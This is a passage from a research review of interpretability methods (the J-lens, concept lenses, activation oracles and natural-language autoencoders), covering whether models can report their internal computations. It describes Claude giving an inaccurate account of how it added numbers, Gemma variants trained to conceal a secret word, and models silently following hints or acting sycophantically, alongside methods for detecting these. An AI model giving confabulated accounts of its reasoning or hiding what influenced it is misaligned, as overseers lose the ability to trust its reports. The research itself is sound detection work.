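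The two-step questions provide stronger evidence, because "ant" is not the answer. The objection could still apply if the "ant" vector contained some of the "6" vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of intermediates with swaps of answers at different layers. If the intermediate worked only through a hidden answer component, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

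They also made the same France-to-China swap in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Each answer changed to the right one for China, so the direction does more than promote a single word. Across 16 such question types, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens misses.

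In another experiment, swapping a word also changed the words before it. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and the J-lens detected "fight" at the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", even though "morning" was not one of the swapped words.

The built-in link therefore weakens the evidence about reports more than the evidence about reasoning. These experiments also don't show that the J-space contains everything a model could say. A direction that produces a word only in answer to one rare question has verbalizable content for that question, but its effect almost vanishes in an average over a thousand ordinary prompts. Some useful information also bypasses the J-space, since a model can continue a Spanish passage in Spanish even after a swap that makes it report the language as French.

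### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. Report swaps had a weak but positive effect. They also used the J-lens to find intermediates in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors, and swapping these intermediates changed the answers. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

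On two-step questions, swapping the answer's vector always worked better than swapping the intermediate's. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the one for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, so the model would not need two separate steps. The timing result counts against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen replication does not rule it out. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing. However, the replication is weakest on the experiment that best answers the objection about built-in effects.

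*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), a post by a self-described beginner, reported a clearer failure. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. Anthropic's J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, which makes this result less damaging. The J-lens did worse at predicting the next five tokens too, a task closer to its purpose. But the post didn't test whether either lens could find unspoken intermediates, and a model with 124 million parameters may have few.

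Detecting hidden behaviour is a harder test for the J-lens. A reader commenting on Nanda's review reported using a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but this lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. The result fits Nanda's view that the J-lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

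### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". It also lists words without the relations between them. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

Gurnee and colleagues' *template lens* covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with it. The word's vector is the average activation at the end of these passages minus the average for other words, corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method relies on correlations, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to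 the answer.

In August 2026, Gong, Huang and Wang, in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, proposed the *Concept Lens*, which doesn't need a fixed list. It works in two steps:

1. **Propose.** It takes highly ranked J-lens tokens as possible first tokens, and has the model complete each one while reading the original prompt. "Black" may become "black hole".
2. **Score.** It asks the model to remember the phrase and then read "The capital of France is Paris". It takes the activations from this unrelated sentence, subtracts their usual values, and checks how closely the result matches the direction of the original activation.

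Taking the activations from a later sentence lets the vector represent the phrase as a whole, whereas averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" would give the same result for "hole black". To check the method, Gong and colleagues split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The method matched at least 98% of the split words to the original word's J-lens vector from among 500 candidates.

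They then tested five open models on 2,400 prompts, each with an unspoken intermediate concept that was several tokens long. The Concept Lens placed this concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. With the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that changes how gradients pass through the model, the figure rose to 54.5%. Swapping the new vectors also moved the models' answers towards those that matched the swapped-in concepts.

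Most failures came from the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts. The first step is also the most likely to use information from outside the activation, because the model processes the prompt again while completing the phrase. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model produced the whole phrase 89.9% of the time. A plausible phrase is therefore evidence about the activation only after the second step has compared it with the activation.

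## What models use but do not report

The J-lens finds concepts that a model is disposed to name. Models also use information that they don't hold in a nameable form, and they sometimes hold a nameable concept that they don't use for the current task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments in which one fact about a text matters to several tasks, but the model's output changes on only some of them when researchers swap the fact's J-lens vectors.

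### One passage, four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The four kinds of task were naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether it switches languages partway through. In every task, at the question's tokens, they swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. The table shows the results for one Spanish passage.

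| Task | Unaltered | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answers on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but hardly affected continuation or detection. Someone who looked only at the lens could easily conclude that the model was using the language's name in all four.

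The result fits global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, and that routine processing does not require this. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the experiment with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses. They note that the swap disrupts only high-level, non-routine behaviour, as the theory predicts.

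This inference has a gap. Gurnee and colleagues describe the surrounding language as overwritten to match the inserted sentence, but their swap covered only the question tokens. The passage's own tokens kept their original activations, including "Spanish", and attention can copy information from them. A model has to attend to a passage to continue it, and every Spanish word it writes is further evidence of the language. To detect a French sentence, it can compare the sentences within the passage.

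The passage was also available when the model had to name the language, and it still answered "French", so the tasks rely on different information. The model may read the language from the question tokens in some tasks and from the passage in others. It may also read the language in different formats, using the J-lens vector in some tasks and something else in others. Only the second possibility would show that continuation bypasses the J-space, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

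Swapping the vectors throughout the passage would be a better test. If the model still continued in Spanish, its choice of language would have to come from outside those vectors. This is plausible because Srivastav changed other models' output language without using the vector for the language's name.

### Counting characters without naming the count

In the second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues applied the swaps at every position. They showed the model passages broken into lines of similar width and asked it to continue the passage, state how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. To continue the passage well, the model has to track line length so that it starts each new line at about the right column.

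For one passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Positions with numbers in the lens's top three | Unaltered | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | breaks the line at about the right column | same break |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | more than 20 | F | S |

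The third task is the most informative because the model never outputs a number, yet numbers appear at more positions than when it states the count. The swap changes the model's answer from "F", for "forty-six", to "S", the first letter of every number in the sixties. The model therefore uses these vectors to work out an answer as well as to say a number. The pattern was the same across eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

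Because the swap covered the passage too, there was no unedited copy of the number vectors for the model to fall back on. In that respect, this experiment is stronger than the one on language. But it has a different weakness. Suppose an activation has coordinates c₁ and c₂ along two J-lens vectors v₁ and v₂. Swapping the coordinates adds

(c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

to the activation. If c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0, this is a large edit. If both are 0.1, the edit is zero. When the model was continuing the passage, numbers were absent from the top of the lens, so their coordinates were probably small and similar. The swap may have changed very little, wherever it was applied.

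Most of the evidence therefore comes from the readout. The model breaks lines in the right place even though the count is missing from the J-lens's top three tokens, which is good evidence that it doesn't hold the count as a prominent, nameable number. The count could still appear lower in the ranking, or the model could represent it along directions that the J-lens misses. Breaking a line also requires only a rough estimate of how full it is, so the model may not use the exact count of 46.

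Adding a number instead of swapping one would avoid the problem of the small edit. Researchers could take the "sixty-five" component from a run where the model has to state a count, and add it at the same strength while the model continues a passage. If the line still broke in the same place, the line-breaking mechanism would not be using the number even though it was clearly present. Nanda does not list the language experiment or the line-length experiment among those replicated on Qwen.

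### Labels that appear when a question asks for them

Asking for the count made it appear in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same with grammar and style. Before each passage, they asked the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions. Verb tense, British spelling and tone gave similar results. The predicted words always fit the property, so the model was using it under both questions.

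In another test, the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python. This raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Across the four properties tested this way, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations but didn't always bring the property's name into the lens. For example, past-tense sentences strongly moved the probe for tense, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

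The lens can therefore include a label that doesn't fit the text or omit one that does. The probe better indicates what kind of text the model has processed, while the lens better indicates what the task has led the model to put into words.

The model can state a line's length when asked, so in an ordinary sense it has access to that information, and calling it "unreportable" is too simple. But the question changes the activations, so a correct answer doesn't show that the count was verbalizable from the activations in the run where nobody asked for it. For the same reason, researchers can't add a question to the prompt and assume that the answer shows what the model would have reported during the original task.

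What the J-lens finds also differs from what a model can access. In the same collection of responses, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research use "W-space" for the hypothetical set of all representations that actually act as a workspace. The J-space may overlap with only part of the W-space, since many concepts have no single-token name and many tokens express no concept. A concept's absence from the J-lens is therefore weaker evidence that the model can't access it than its absence from the W-space would be.

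### The risk of circularity

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that can proceed without the J-space "automatic", and add that this independence could define automaticity in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is true by definition. To make the claim testable, researchers need another way to decide which tasks are automatic, and they need to apply it before they look at the J-space.

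Intuition doesn't settle which tasks need the J-space. Detecting a switch of language requires the model to follow an instruction, judge a text and answer yes or no, so before seeing the results one might well have grouped it with explicit report. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a task needs the J-space when the model must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, but they acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks meet this description.

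Naming a concept is also hard to classify. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the implied concept's J-lens vector in either the early or the late part of the range where the lens is informative.

| Layers edited | Naming the implied concept | Avoiding it |
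|---|---|---|
| Early (38–54% of depth) | almost unaffected | failures rose about fivefold |
| Late (75–92% of depth) | less likely | failures became even rarer |

Removing another concept from the same category at the same strength raised the failure rate much less, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result across the 63 items. In the late layers, the vector seems to push the model towards saying the word. In the early layers, the model needs the vector to avoid the word but not to say it. Whether a task "uses the J-space" therefore depends partly on the layer.

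Dehaene and colleagues describe a test that avoids the circularity, based on experiments in which people and animals have to connect two events across a delay. The model receives sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" is always followed eventually by "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired the model's completions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The researchers choose the gap length without reference to the J-space, so the result could have been different.

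### Removing the strongest J-space directions

The swaps change one concept at a time. To test more broadly which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in the unaltered run, to disrupt the model's reasoning without blocking the word it was about to output. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

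Heavy ablation cut accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less. Where they changed, the model had often lost information it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. It still wrote fluently, but its continuations became more generic.

They then ran a battery of fourteen tests. Twelve of them fall into two groups:

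| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a text (SQuAD) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarizing |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Translating |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet |
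| | Writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without these directions, the model can still parse and classify text but has trouble generating content that depends on what it has inferred. The gap may also arise partly because the tasks in the left column mostly require picking a label, an option or a phrase already in the prompt, while those in the right column require producing words the prompt doesn't contain. The need to recall facts can't be what separates the columns, because both test factual knowledge, with multiple-choice questions on the left and trivia questions on the right.

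The ablation might especially impair open-ended answers because J-lens vectors also promote words that come later in the output. The exemption protects a word the model is about to say, but not one it will need in the next line of a sonnet. Harder tasks may also be more sensitive to any kind of damage. Comparison with Haiku 4.5 helps show the size of the loss, but not how much equally large edits in other directions would reduce performance on each test. Matching the tasks for difficulty, and asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options, would help separate these explanations.

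The other two tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing moves intermediate results out of the J-space and into the text. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, the model has to hold 21 and then 42 in its activations. If it writes "21", the number becomes part of the input for every later token, so the next step can use it.

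The exemption rule probably contributes to this result. Just before the model writes "42", that number is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers directly, "42" is never the next token, so the exemption doesn't apply. The size of the difference therefore partly reflects how the researchers designed the ablation. This is compatible with the proposed explanation, since writing a result down does turn it from a hidden step into an output.

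A report can depend on the J-space without being accurate. Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content while models narrated their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote coherently but used far less language about feelings and experience, and control edits of the same size had little effect. The same happened when the models described a person waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The removal therefore seems to affect how models describe experience in general, and the result doesn't show whether their descriptions of themselves were true.

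### How a model explains its own addition

Explaining how one reached an answer is harder than naming a language or a number. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compared that computation with the model's own explanation. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, then the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the model can reach the answer without carrying.

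When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is partly right, because the model does handle the last digits separately, but it leaves out the estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers didn't find. Ordinary training doesn't force a model's explanation to match its computation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations, but learned to add by being trained towards correct predictions.

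The explanation might describe a real calculation, but not the one that produced the answer. The model may work out that 6 + 9 = 15 and carry the 1 for the first time while writing the explanation.

The model may have had nothing better to report because some arithmetic takes place outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-lens vectors influence one another while Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The result of the first addition, 21, appeared among the vectors, but swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so they conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. The multiplication was visible in the J-space, where a vector for "doubled" was active. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

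If models report from the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 should be able to report correctly that it doubled 21, but should have little information for explaining how it got 21. This remains a hypothesis because the study of Haiku used a different calculation and a different model, most of the influence on Sonnet 4.5's answer did not pass through the vectors that the researchers could name, and they didn't ask Sonnet 4.5 to explain itself. Dehaene and colleagues also connect the addition case to the limits of the J-space, but say that the link isn't yet sufficiently documented.

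### What people can report about their own thinking

People also give convincing explanations that don't match what happened. Šekrst and Geld trace this line of research back to 1977, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain them using the context and general beliefs about how such judgements are made. Such an explanation is right only if the general belief happens to fit the case. A model's claim that it added two numbers by carrying is the same kind of explanation, since it is a good guess at how someone would add them.

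Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers buy a product without seeing an advertisement, and 60 out of 100 buy it after seeing one. If the advertisement puts nobody off, it persuaded 20 of those 60 buyers. The other 40 would have bought it anyway, and are right if they say the advertisement didn't influence them. The group result shows that the advertisement works, but it can't show that any particular buyer who denies its influence is mistaken.

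Šekrst and Geld reply that they need only the weaker claim that a report can be coherent without being accurate. For language models, researchers can also answer the objection directly by comparing a model's explanation of a single run with the effects of edits to that run.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues found a way to check people's individual reports of why they made a choice. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked participants why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and those for real choices. The researchers could tell which explanations were false because they had recorded the original choices.

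This effect, called *choice blindness*, doesn't show that people make up every explanation from nothing. According to Šekrst and Geld, a 2021 brain–computer interface study found that reports combined internal evidence about the decision with outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

The language swap reverses the conflict in choice blindness, where experimenters change the outside evidence and many reports match it. Here the passage stays Spanish while researchers change an internal state, and the model's report matches the internal state. We don't yet know whether models also weigh the two sources. Researchers could investigate this by varying the strength of the swap and the amount of Spanish text to find the point where the answer changes from "Spanish" to "French".

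Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can often report information they were already attending to during a task, but that explaining why they did something takes further inference and is less reliable. This distinction makes sense of both the successes and the failures, since the answers "Spanish" and "46" report information, while the story about carrying explains a process. A model may therefore name an intermediate result correctly and still be wrong about how it computed that result, unless further training teaches it to explain its own computations.

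The way researchers collect a report also matters. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people thought aloud. On average, simply voicing their thoughts had no detectable effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. A model's written reasoning differs from simply voicing thoughts because later steps can use what the model has written, and the GSM8K results suggest that they do. Unlike an explanation requested after the answer, written reasoning can therefore be part of how a model solves a problem.

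Dehaene and colleagues, drawing on Ericsson and Simon, say that human introspection is real but largely limited to slow, step-by-step computations. If the same is true of language models, they should explain a chain of steps such as 21, 42, 49 more accurately than a sum that two paths compute in parallel. Testing this would mean asking a model to explain many calculations of both kinds, and checking each step it mentions by changing the corresponding activation in the original run.

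## Whether a trained reader reports the activation or guesses

When a model explains how it added two numbers, it may describe how people add instead of what it did. Similarly, a trained reader such as an activation oracle gives a fluent answer to a question whether or not the activations it receives contain the answer. Even a correct answer may be inferred from something else, or be a lucky guess.

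### Training an activation oracle

The method in *Activation Oracles* starts with a copy of the model under study, the *target*, and trains a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

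new h = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its size. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The target has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about them.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** These come from seven existing datasets on properties such as sentiment, language and truth.
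- **Missing text.** The oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that come just before or just after the ones whose activations it received.

Someone with the target's text could give many of these answers without seeing its activations. Training therefore rewards the oracle for recovering the text as well as for reading what the target has computed from it.

### Four sources of a correct answer

Suppose the target has read "My grandmother grew up in Osaka", and someone asks the oracle which currency she used as a child. The answer "yen" could come from four sources, often in combination.

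| Source | How it leads to "yen" | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | The target has already computed "Japan" or "yen" | Teach the target something that neither the text nor the reader contains |
| The input text | The oracle recovers "Osaka" and works out the rest | Give a model the text in place of the activations |
| The question's wording | "Currency" leaves only a few likely answers | Ask the same question about an unrelated activation |
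| The reader's own knowledge | The oracle's weights link Osaka to the yen | Teach the reader something that the target doesn't know |

If the oracle recovers "Osaka", the activation must have preserved some of the text. But this doesn't show that the target connected Osaka with Japan.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two forerunners of the activation oracle: a reader trained only on questions about hidden instructions, and an untrained copy of the target. *Privileged information* here means information that someone can get from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

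The first test used a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as the currency of the United States. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader got 64% right on average and the untrained copy got 38%. Given only the text, without activations, the same model also got 64%. Ministral 8B got 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for the trained reader. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of privileged information.

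The readers could still have been using the activations in a way that happened to give the same score. To test whether recovered text was enough, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. The average over the six kinds of fact was again 64%. When the separate model had only one activation to work from, it rebuilt the text much less well, and this approach matched the untrained reader on only about half of the kinds of fact.

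A third experiment gave the target knowledge that the reader lacked. The researchers trained targets on biographies of made-up people, in three versions. In the first, each person had attributes associated with their name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both names and attributes were invented words. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

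| Biographies | Trained reader | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Invented words | 0% | 0% |

The reader's answers about people whose attributes had been shuffled matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. If it had been reporting what the target had learned, shuffling the attributes should have made little difference.

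The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reader that was never trained on an invented word may be unable to output it even if the activation encodes it. It is also unclear how much the activations contained. In a related version with at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time.

The reverse experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers taught the invented biographies to the reader and used an ordinary Llama as the target. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the target had never encountered these people, but the trained reader scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Its answers came from its own weights, whether it recognized the names or guessed among the words it had learned.

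### Secrets that are not in the text

Activation oracles have also recovered information that neither the text nor their own knowledge could easily supply. *Activation Oracles* tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't contain the word, and it had never trained on activations from a modified model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also outperformed earlier interpretability methods on two other kinds of secret, but a method that used only prompts outperformed the oracle on one of the three kinds.

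These results are compatible with the zeros for invented biographies. The secrets were ordinary words such as "gold" and "moon", which the oracle had already learned, and the target's training had centred on them. An invented person's favourite drink is a word the reader has never learned, and the target may not represent it until asked about it. Together, the two studies suggest that a reader can name a familiar concept that is prominent in an activation, but is likely to fill in anything else from what it has learned itself.

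Better training data can make guessing less rewarding. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, split a model's written reasoning into two parts and had another model write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the training questions about hidden instructions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes, such as using several layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

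The way researchers score an oracle can also make it look worse than it is. On one task, the original oracle had to say whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). Its accuracy was 50%, which looks like guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, even though it answered "No" to almost everything.

Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the items where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. This filter removes guesses that change from one answer to the next, but it would not remove a stable guess, such as one about someone's country based on their name.

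### Whether models explain themselves better than other models do

If a reader's own knowledge is a problem, a copy of the target might be the best reader, since it starts with the same knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested this by training different models to explain the same target. The target stayed fixed, so "explaining itself" means that a trained copy explains the original.

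In one task, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", patched in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the result. The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In another, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

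| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training accounted for most of the difference, but the copy of Qwen also beat Llama on both tasks. Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

A third task suggests that part of this advantage comes from having similar activations. Explainers described features of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions, and a judge scored the descriptions against existing labels from 0 to 100. A copy of the same model scored 76.2, but the older Llama 3 8B did as well, with 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 63.9. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map that aligned the target's activations with its own.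 A different model therefore starts at a disadvantage partly because it has to learn to translate the vectors.

This can't explain the hint task, where the explainer reads only text. But a copy of Qwen can process the question and reach roughly the answer Qwen would give without the hint, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy would then be repeating the target's computation, which is useful but different from observing what happened in the original run.

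The advantage also disappeared in a broader test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change some behaviour. One copy of each model learned from about 24,000 examples about itself, and another copy learned from the same number about the other model. Copies trained on the other model predicted its behaviour as well as that model's own copy did.

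Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that the questions are so varied that both models are still learning the target's general habits and would need more data before any inside information could help. Another possible explanation is that a copy answers by repeating the target's processing. It can work out a one-letter answer this way in a single step, but it can't easily simulate a long reply to an edited prompt before answering yes or no.

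### Three ways to predict a story

Readers can also disagree because they pick up different facts. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (June 2026), Bai compared self-reports, activation oracles and NLAs on stories that a model had not yet written. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B received a request such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", and another model wrote questions about the finished story, such as whether the lighthouse was old. Qwen itself and the oracles then had to answer these questions from the request or its activations.

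Training improved both methods slightly, and the trained oracle did about as well as the trained self-report, so adding activations brought no clear benefit. A copy that had not been trained to read activations also had some success when they were inserted, so much of the score may come from the model's general ability to guess what such a story will contain.

The NLA receives no questions, so Bai had a judge model extract predictions from the NLA's descriptions of every token in the request. After the judge dropped those that only repeated the request, 60.8% of the remaining predictions matched the story. To interpret this figure, we would need to know how often predictions written from the request alone match the story, since some are easy to make without seeing an activation. For example, a story about a lighthouse keeper is likely to include a storm.

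The NLA's descriptions left more than 95% of the benchmark questions unanswered. When Bai turned the NLA's predictions into questions for the other methods, the trained self-report answered 47.7% correctly and the trained oracle 27.3%. The methods therefore cover different facts, so one can't be used to grade another.

Bai suggests that the methods may read different parts of the same computation, reflect different mechanisms, or produce some output that has little to do with the computation. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The questions may also contribute to the differences, since self-reports and oracles are prompted for a specific detail, while the NLA's text contains whatever helped to rebuild activations during training. Some details may not be in the activations yet, because the model hasn't started writing.

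A reader's own prompt can distort its answer. In a separate test, an oracle trained on the story task was asked whether an interaction was a test of the model, and its answer mentioned a "structured format" and a "specific layer". Both phrases describe the oracle's prompt, which contained a row of question marks and a layer number, not the text that the target had processed. Bai didn't see this in oracles with broader training.

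### Did the hint change the answer?

Trained readers would be most useful for questions that the text can't settle, such as whether something in the prompt changed the model's answer. If a user hints that the answer is D and the model answers D, it may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen D without it. Researchers find out by running the model again without the hint.

Denamganaï used this method on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B with multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The hints included a professor's opinion and a piece of code that appeared to contain the grading rule. One question worked as follows:

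| Run | Hint points to | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | B |
| The hint changes the answer | D | D |
| Control | B | B |

In both the control run and the run where the hint mattered, a hint names a letter and the model gives that letter, so the two texts look the same. A reader had to choose between an account in which the hint drove the answer and one in which the model reached it on its own.

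A reader can score well on this test just by knowing the right answers. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. Guessing that the hint mattered whenever it was wrong gives an AUROC of 0.82 on MMLU, one of the two question sets, without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on subsets where every hint was wrong, so this shortcut couldn't help.

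At the token where the model was about to answer, a linear probe separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on the other question set for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The NLA descriptions at that token did not mention a hint in any of the 465 cases for Qwen or 630 for Gemma. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Judging the accounts with these descriptions achieved at most 8% of the possible improvement over judging them with mismatched descriptions. Using the logit lens or an activation oracle instead achieved at most 5%.

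The descriptions also gave a reader almost no help with a much easier question, which type of hint the prompt contained, even though the answer is plain from the text. So the problem isn't specific to causes, because the descriptions at this token leave out the hint altogether. A description at another token, such as one inside the hint, might mention it. The oracle also had a hard task, because its only instruction was "Describe this text." and its activations came from a layer it had not been trained on. It might do better if asked directly about the hint.

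The second run shows only whether the answer would have been different without the hint. In a control run, the model might still copy its letter from the hint, even though it would have reached the same letter alone. A description saying that the model followed the hint would then describe the computation correctly, but the test would count it as wrong.

### A smaller audit of influence

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (August 2026), Sood ran a similar test on opinions. Two models answered survey questions with and without an influence, such as a stranger's stated preference or the claim that most people had chosen a certain option. Sood counted an influence as successful if the answer changed towards the option it favoured, then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA descriptions.

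The classifier predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992 and the direction of the influence with 0.814, but whether the influence had changed the answer with only 0.601. Even that small success may have come from the answer itself, which gives some information about whether it changed:

| Influence | NLA description | Answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
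| What most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

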